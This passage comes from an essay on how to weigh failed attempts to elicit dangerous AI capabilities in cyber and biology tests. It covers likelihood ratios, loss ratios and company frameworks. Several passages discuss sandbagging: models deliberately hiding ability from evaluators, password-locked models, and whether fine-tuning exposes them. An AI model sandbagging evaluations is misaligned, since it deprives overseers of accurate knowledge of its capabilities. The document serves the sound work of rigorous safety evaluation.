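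The May result also affects how to interpret the April one. Before May, no model had completed Cooling Tower, and a tester might have allowed a 20% chance (assumed) that some fault made it impossible. For a model that only just meets the solo claim, the likelihood ratio would then have been 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.48. The May success mostly ruled out such a fault, provided AISI had not repaired anything in between, and lowered the ratio to 0.35. This made the April failure stronger evidence of inability. But the success also supports a higher prior, since a close relative of the April checkpoint turned out to have the ability. A tester who started at 30% would have had a posterior of 17% in April. With the new ratio and a prior raised to 40% (assumed), the posterior would be 19%, so the two effects nearly cancel.

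### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead of running a model by itself. In the study, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, with no human guidance, to work through tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet. The others also had the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so these models are well over a year old.

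To complete the core sequence, a participant had to succeed at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%).

The capability hypothesis is that access to these models doubles a novice's chance of completing the core sequence. The alternative is that access makes no difference. The assumed prior for doubling is 20–50%, with the rest on no effect.

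#### How well the counts separate the two

Nine people completed the sequence. If access made no difference, each of the nine would have had a 77/153 chance of coming from the group with models, or 50%, because the groups were almost the same size. If access doubled the success rate, the chance would be 154/230, or 67%. (This treats completion as rare, which it was.) The probability that exactly four of the nine come from the group with models is then 24.4% with no effect and 10.0% with doubling:

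likelihood ratio = 0.100 / 0.244 = 0.41

The failure to find a benefit cuts the odds of doubling by a factor of about 2.5. The posterior is between 9% and 29%.

The trial had little chance of detecting a doubling. If the true success rates were 6.6% without models and 13.2% with them, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level (one-sided) just under 30% of the time. With no effect, it would find one about 2% of the time, because the test is conservative when successes are rare. A reader who knew only that the result was "not significant" should therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for a doubling versus no effect. The actual counts are stronger evidence against a doubling because the group with models did slightly worse, a detail lost when the result is reported only as "negative". To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the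 trial would have needed about 250 people in each group.

The same nine completions are much better evidence against a very large effect. The likelihood ratio of a fivefold increase against no effect is about 0.03. So someone who feared that chatbots from mid-2025 would turn most novices into competent virologists should have become much less worried, while someone who feared a doubling should have changed their view only a little.

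#### The researchers' own estimate

Because completions were so rare, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, after seeing the main result. For the core sequence, they estimated that access multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability that access helped at all. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

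If we assume the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, these intervals give about a 7% chance that access at least doubled the success rate for the core sequence, and about a 13% chance for a typical task. The same assumption reproduces the published 77.8%.

The two calculations compare different hypotheses. Comparing "no effect" with "doubled" leaves out the possibility that access helped somewhat, which the fuller model favours. Other results also fit a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. More of them succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The 21 steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reached a late step had passed the early ones, but a tester who looked only at final completions would still miss most of this evidence.

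The cell culture result also shows why a hypothesis that an assistant doubles the success rate has to specify the task. In that task, 55.3% already succeeded with the internet alone, so no assistant could have doubled the rate.

#### Who and what the result covers

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had four hours of training in using language models. On molecular cloning, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and participants had trouble getting correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A user with more skill at prompting might have got better results from the same models, so the trial is weaker evidence about skilled users than about novices.

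The result is much less informative about the models of December 2026, which reflect more than a year of further progress. The posterior of 9–29% applies to the models of mid-2025, and a developer who quoted it for a new release would need a separate argument that models' laboratory advice had not improved since then.

### GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber's Elite challenges

FrontierCyber is Irregular's suite of challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, it has no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the Elite group. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

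The capability hypothesis is that GPT-6 Astra, in Irregular's set-up, can solve at least one Elite challenge in a reasonable number of attempts. The assumed prior is 10–50%. Irregular grouped the challenges by *predicted* difficulty, and the success rates make the prediction look doubtful:

| Group | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
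| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's failure on every Elite challenge could then be bad luck, depending on how many there were. If its success rate were 39%, as on the Hard challenges, it would fail all of three Elite challenges 23% of the time, but all of ten only 0.7% of the time. Unless the group is very small, Elite challenges are harder for it. A low but real success rate is much more difficult to exclude, since a model that could solve 5% of such challenges would fail all of ten 60% of the time.

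#### A posterior without a control

The sensitivity is the missing number. Neither model in Irregular's comparison can act as a positive control, because neither solved an Elite challenge. Without a control, the most a tester can do is give the posterior for each possible sensitivity:

| Assumed prior | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
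| 30% | 28% | 23% | 18% | 11% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 33% | 23% | 9.1% |

The high values on the right are hard to justify. Nobody planted a flaw in these systems, so a challenge may have no solution that any attacker could find. Suppose a tester assigns a 30% chance that none of the Elite challenges can be solved within the test's budget. Then even a model with all the skill needed to attack hardened targets would have at least a 30% chance of failing them all, so the test's sensitivity to that broader skill could be at most 0.7.

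Irregular's figures also suggest that scores on the suite are not very stable. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the earlier report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later one. If Irregular had only added challenges and kept the old results, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones. Either the new challenges were far easier than the old ones, or Sol did better on the old ones the second time, in which case some of its earlier failures were false negatives.

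If a human team solved an Elite challenge, that would show the challenge has a solution. If another model solved one, that would provide the first control. Testers could then run that model several times and replace the table with a single column, as they can for Zero Energy with the Astra models.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed Zero Energy in every finished run. This is compatible with its result on the Elite challenges because the two test different capabilities. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The Elite challenges are closer to the exploit criterion and Zero Energy to the attack criterion. Because meeting either criterion is enough, a failure on the Elite challenges could not have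 shown that GPT-6 Astra was below the threshold, however sensitive the challenges were.

### The four results compared

All the priors in the table are assumed. Where a sensitivity depends on another assumed number, the table names it.

| Capability hypothesis | Prior | Sensitivity and its source | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy: Sol is as reliable as the Astra models | 5–30% | 0.90–0.98, from 23 control runs and an assumed 2–10% chance of a shared fault | 0.02–0.10 | 0.1–4% |
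| Zero Energy: Sol succeeds one time in ten with better elicitation | 20–60% | 0.22–0.72, from an assumed 12 runs and an assumed success rate of 2–10% in AISI's set-up | 0.28–0.78 | 7–54% |
| Cooling Tower: the April checkpoint completes the whole range alone | 20–40% | 0.65–0.94, from the one-in-ten threshold, the newer checkpoint's 3 in 10, and an assumed ten attempts | 0.055–0.35 | 1.4–19% |
| Cooling Tower: the April checkpoint completes the industrial part | 40–80% | 0.33–0.47, from the row above and an assumed overlap of one half | 0.53–0.67 | 26–73% |
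| Biology trial: mid-2025 models double novices' success | 20–50% | Just under 0.3 for a significant result, from the size of the trial | 0.41, from the actual counts | 9–29% |
| FrontierCyber: GPT-6 Astra can solve an Elite challenge | 10–50% | Unknown, with no control; 0.1–0.9 assumed | 0.1–0.9 | 1–47% |

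## What should be decided when the prior and the sensitivity are disputed?

The posterior for the solo claim about Cooling Tower came out between 1.4% and 19%. A developer cannot tell from that range alone whether it may skip a precaution, because the answer also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### The loss ratio

The developer can treat a capable model as safe, or it can take precautions against a model that turns out to be incapable. Kaur divides the cost of the first mistake by the cost of the second and calls the result the loss ratio, L. Skipping the precaution has the lower expected cost when:

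P(capable) × L ≤ P(not capable)

Both probabilities are posteriors, so the posterior odds must be no higher than 1/L. Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of the failure ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With a 20% prior, the prior odds are 0.25. If L is 100, the failure's likelihood ratio can be at most 0.04, so a test without false positives needs a sensitivity of at least 0.96. The table gives the required sensitivity for other cases.

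| Prior | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No test needed | 0.81 | 0.981 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

In the first cell, the capability is so unlikely, and a mistake would do so little harm, that the developer could skip the precaution without testing. At L = 100, the highest acceptable posterior is just under 1%.

L is the expected cost of releasing a capable model without precautions, divided by the cost of an unnecessary precaution. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and such a release adds a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the expected cost is $1 billion. If the precaution costs $10 million, L is 100. A developer that counts only its own losses will arrive at a much lower L, because it pays for the precaution while the public would suffer most of the pandemic's harm. Regulators therefore have a reason to set L themselves.

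Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate to work out what a regulator with L = 100 and even prior odds should demand of a benchmark. The likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less, which requires 915 prompts without a harmful output if the harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### A better test or better safeguards?

The same rule gives the value of a test. This example again uses the 20% prior and L = 100, with losses measured in units of one unnecessary precaution. A developer that always takes the precaution loses 0.8 units on average, because there is an 80% chance that the model lacks the capability.

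A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 saves the developer nothing. A failure leaves a 4.8% chance that the model is capable, which is still too high, so the developer takes the precaution whatever the result. With a sensitivity of 0.98, the developer can skip the precaution after a failure. It then wrongly clears a capable model 0.4% of the time, at a cost of 100 units, for an average loss of 0.4. The better test is worth the other 0.4 units. In general, if p is the prior and the precaution is the default, a test saves:

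(1 − p) − p(1 − s)L

If this is negative, the test has no value for the decision. Here its value stays at zero until the sensitivity s reaches 0.96, and each further percentage point adds 0.2 units. Spending money to raise s from 0.6 to 0.8 would be a waste unless the result also served some other purpose.

Safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, reduce the harm a missed capability can do. If they stop 80% of that harm, they cut the expected harm by a factor of five, as much as raising s from 0.80 to 0.96 would. They also lower L from 100 to 20 in the remaining decision whether to delay the release or restrict it further, so a sensitivity of 0.80 is enough. Safeguards help even if the testers have badly overestimated s.

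Safeguards can fail too, sometimes for mundane reasons. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. In August, to reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Some of the lifted blocks may have been justified, but the size of the cut suggests that the safeguards had hindered biologists considerably.

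### The case against the numbers

These calculations need a prior, a sensitivity and a loss ratio (L), and nobody has measured any of them for the most serious dangers. The prior depends on which trend the tester extrapolates. Sensitivity usually comes from opinion or from a control that differs from the model under test. To set L, someone has to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

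The choice of prior and sensitivity can decide the outcome. A developer who picks a prior of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.9 gets a posterior of 1.1%, while a critic who picks 40% and 0.5 gets 25% from the same failed attempt. Neither choice is absurd, and a developer who knows which posterior it needs can work backwards to the inputs. Readers who see "1.1%" in a safety report will take it for a measurement and remember it after they have forgotten the caveats. The calculation also covers only the causes of failure that somebody thought of.

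Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their safety case partly for this reason. They argue that tying test results to a numerical risk threshold would "suggest a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not ...". They concede that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation but consider it more honest for now.

Statisticians who distrust priors can instead control error rates by testing against an unacceptable success rate, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do. This requires no prior, an auditor can check the arithmetic, and over many releases a developer with a 5% error rate will clear at most about 5% of the unacceptable models. Kaur recommends publishing a confidence bound even when a result is too weak to support anything else. For example, no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and none in 2,100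 gives 0.14%. This is a very good way to report a negative result when the trials are independent and the set-up works. But the guarantee accounts only for chance, so it doesn't protect against a broken server or a sandbagging model. Whether 5% is tolerable also depends on how common capable models are and how much harm missing one would do, so choosing it still requires a judgment about the prior and L.

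Much of the objection is right, and it is a good reason not to publish a single posterior. It is a much weaker reason to reject the method, because a qualitative judgement that a model is "unlikely" to be capable depends on the same three inputs without stating them. Critics can challenge a stated sensitivity of 0.9 more easily than the statement "we tested thoroughly".

### Finding out which disagreements matter

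A developer can publish the likelihood ratio, or a range for it, and let readers use their own priors. With a prior of 5–20% and a sensitivity of 0.7–0.9, the posterior lies between 0.5% and 7%. If the decision requires a posterior below 10%, people don't need to agree on the exact inputs within those ranges.

The break-even prior is often more useful than the posterior. It is the highest prior at which a failed elicitation attempt still leaves the posterior at or below the target. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a failed attempt meets a 2% target only if the prior was below about 9%.

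| Sensitivity | Target 1% | Target 2% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 9.3% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 17% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 67% | 84% |

People usually find it easier to say whether their prior was above or below 9% than to name it exactly. Someone who hesitates between 2% and 6% doesn't have to choose, because both are below 9%.

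The same calculation also gives the minimum sensitivity each expert needs to accept the result. With a 2% target for the posterior probability, an expert whose prior is 5% needs a sensitivity of at least 0.61, and an expert whose prior is 30% needs 0.95. If experiments with positive controls give an estimate of 0.97, both should accept the result, and if they give 0.5, neither should. The experts disagree about the decision only when the estimate falls between 0.61 and 0.95, and a better control would then help more than another argument about trends.

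### Taking the worst prior that everyone allows

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a formal version of this idea, called conservative Bayesian inference. They may have to judge a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor, after it has completed a long series of tests without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that an assessor may have enough evidence to justify a few statements about the prior for how often the system fails, but not a complete prior. The assessor therefore takes every prior that fits those statements, updates each on the test results, and uses the least favourable answer.

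Suppose the capability hypothesis is that an AI model has a success rate of at least 1% per attempt, and the model fails 300 independent attempts. If a panel agrees only that the hypothesis has a prior probability of at most 20%, the failures don't lower that upper limit. One prior that fits the agreement puts 20% on a rate of exactly 1% and 80% on rates just below it. The 300 failures are almost equally likely at all these rates, so the posterior probability of the hypothesis can still be about 20%.

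Now the panel also agrees that there is at least a 60% chance that the success rate is below one in 10,000. The worst prior puts 60% on a rate of one in 10,000, 20% just below 1%, and 20% at 1%. A model at 1% fails all 300 attempts 4.9% of the time, and a model at one in 10,000 does so 97% of the time:

0.2 × 0.049 / (0.2 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 0.049 + 0.6 × 0.970) = 1.6%

A more ordinary prior gives a far lower figure. If the 20% is spread evenly over all rates from 1% to 100%, and the other 80% is placed on a rate of one in 10,000, the posterior is about 0.004%. Most of that extra confidence comes from the shape of the prior, which the panel never agreed on.

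Nobody believes the worst prior, which concentrates probability at two or three exact rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the same point, and describes such priors as conservative readings of the evidence that are consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one.

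The method suits disputes about AI well because it shows a panel which further points it would help to agree on. But it gives the most pessimistic member a lot of power over the answer, since each agreed statement must be weak enough for that person to accept. It can also count caution twice. L already reflects how bad a missed capability would be, so a developer who combines a worst-case posterior with a high L will take more precautions than the expected losses justify.

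### Inability arguments

Developers mostly present negative results as part of an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template tests the easiest routes to serious harm, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage anything harder. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds of attack the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures help little once a developer has published the model's weights, because other people can keep copies.

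The template also allows for imperfect elicitation by setting the capability threshold conservatively. A lower pass mark increases sensitivity but also causes more false alarms. If it raises s from 0.8 to 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 0 to 0.3, a failure's likelihood ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.07. With a 20% prior, the posterior is then 1.8% instead of 4.8%. But 30% of incapable models set off false alarms, so the lower mark is worthwhile only if the developer can investigate alarms easily.

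Goemans and colleagues treat fine-tuning as evidence that a model is not sandbagging. It is good evidence only under three conditions:

1. A model that would sandbag on the test also sandbags on the training tasks. If testers split ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, a model that sandbags on just one of them may never do so in training.
2. The training signal penalises sandbagging. Weak demonstrations left part of the ability hidden in the password-locked models, and human graders may be unable to tell a model's best work from its second best.
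3. Training removes what it penalises. A handful of demonstrations may be too few.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, given those before it, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. The sensitivity to sandbagging models would then be about 0.73 at best, unless some other method catches them.

A developer can argue instead that the model is unlikely to sandbag. It might show that the model cannot come up with a sandbagging strategy when asked, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it doesn't fail easy tasks while passing hard ones. The first of these has become harder to show as models have improved.

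### "Cannot rule out"

Company frameworks increasingly put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require its stricter "ASL-3" protections, so it released the model with them. This fits the loss-ratio rule. At L = 100, a developer should take the precaution at any posterior above 1%, even if it thinks the model probably lacks the capability.

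Since no test can bring the probability to zero, "cannot rule out" means little without a number or at least a standard. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This change allows for degrees of belief, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a result should have changed the decision.

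The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, addresses the sensitivity itself. It commits signatories of its safety chapter to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must elicit at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers, and test the model with at least the tools it will have in use. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicited tests. It does not require developers to measure the sensitivity, so a developer could comply in full and still have no likelihood ratio to report.

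### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic's biology tests illustrate these disputes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *novel* weapons.

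Anthropic has judged three successive models to be above the first threshold and below the second. In June, it called its judgement on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it held the judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. In November, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so these judgements may not all concern the same capability hypothesis.

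Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results for the newest model. Participants used it on two stand-in projects, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which technical details mattered and how novel its ideas were. But 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

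The low feasibility scores are evidence that the model is below CB-2, but the extra time saved is evidence that it is closer to CB-2 than its predecessor was. Teams also had significant operational problems that the model did not necessarily cause, which lowers the test's sensitivity. No model is known to be at CB-2, so there is no positive control.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the threshold, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it. This matters because the test's sensitivity has no definite value until someone defines a positive result. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, for example if someone finds a way round the models' typical failures. The tests may therefore be fairly sensitive to gradual improvement but much less sensitive to a sudden jump, which is the change that matters most.

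*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the previous model, also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found reasons to give the tests less weight. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated task, designing RNA sequences, the model had a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours of expert time. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and ask Anthropic to show how the model's score changes with a larger budget. They were most concerned that no outside group had checked the biological and chemical assessment.

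For Mythos 5.2, a rough calculation that assumes a prior of 5–20% and a sensitivity of 0.3–0.8 gives a posterior for CB-2 between 1.0% and 15% after the negative result. At L = 100, even the low end is slightly too high to go without precautions.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available version, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. If we also assume that such measures stop 90% of the harm, L falls to 10 for the question of whether to do more. A reader who puts the sensitivity at 0.5 should then accept Anthropic's decision if their prior was below about 17%. At a sensitivity of 0.3, the limit is 12.5%. The decision is therefore reasonable for many readers, though this depends more on the safeguards than on the tests.

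*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic had responded to both thresholds when it released Mythos 5, although the model met only the first. It proposes adding warning levels between the two, based on which bottlenecks in weapon-making a model removes. These would also help estimate the test's sensitivity, because some models would reach the lower levels and could serve as controls for those parts of the test.

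Evaluators should also apply the same standard to alarming and reassuring results. In one test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This is fair, since a success on a test that most models pass is weak evidence. But if simulated targets make a success unconvincing, evaluators should discount a failure against them just as much.

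### What to report

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields to fill in for each type of harm before the result goes into a safety case. Developers report far less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on one another.

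A few figures largely determine what to conclude from a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability. The table gives their values for the solo claim about Cooling Tower.

| What to report | Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability hypothesis | Working alone in AISI's set-up, with 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completes the range in at least one attempt in ten |
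| Trials and successes | 0 of 10 complete attempts (the ten is assumed) |
| Effect of the budget | Performance still improving at 100 million tokens |
| Sensitivity and its source | 0.65–0.94, from the one-in-ten threshold and a newer checkpoint used as a control |
| False-positive rate | Assumed to be 0, since luck is very unlikely to complete the attack |
| Likelihood ratio of the failure | 0.055–0.35 |
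| Break-even prior for a 5% posterior | 13–49% |

The developer should record its prior, its loss ratio and the result that would count as a success before the test, and publish them separately. Using this table, a reader whose prior was 10% can conclude that the 5% target is met at every sensitivity in the range, while a reader whose prior was 60% can't conclude this at any of them. For a reader whose prior was 30%, the target is met only if the sensitivity is above about 0.88, and more runs of the control could help settle whether it is.
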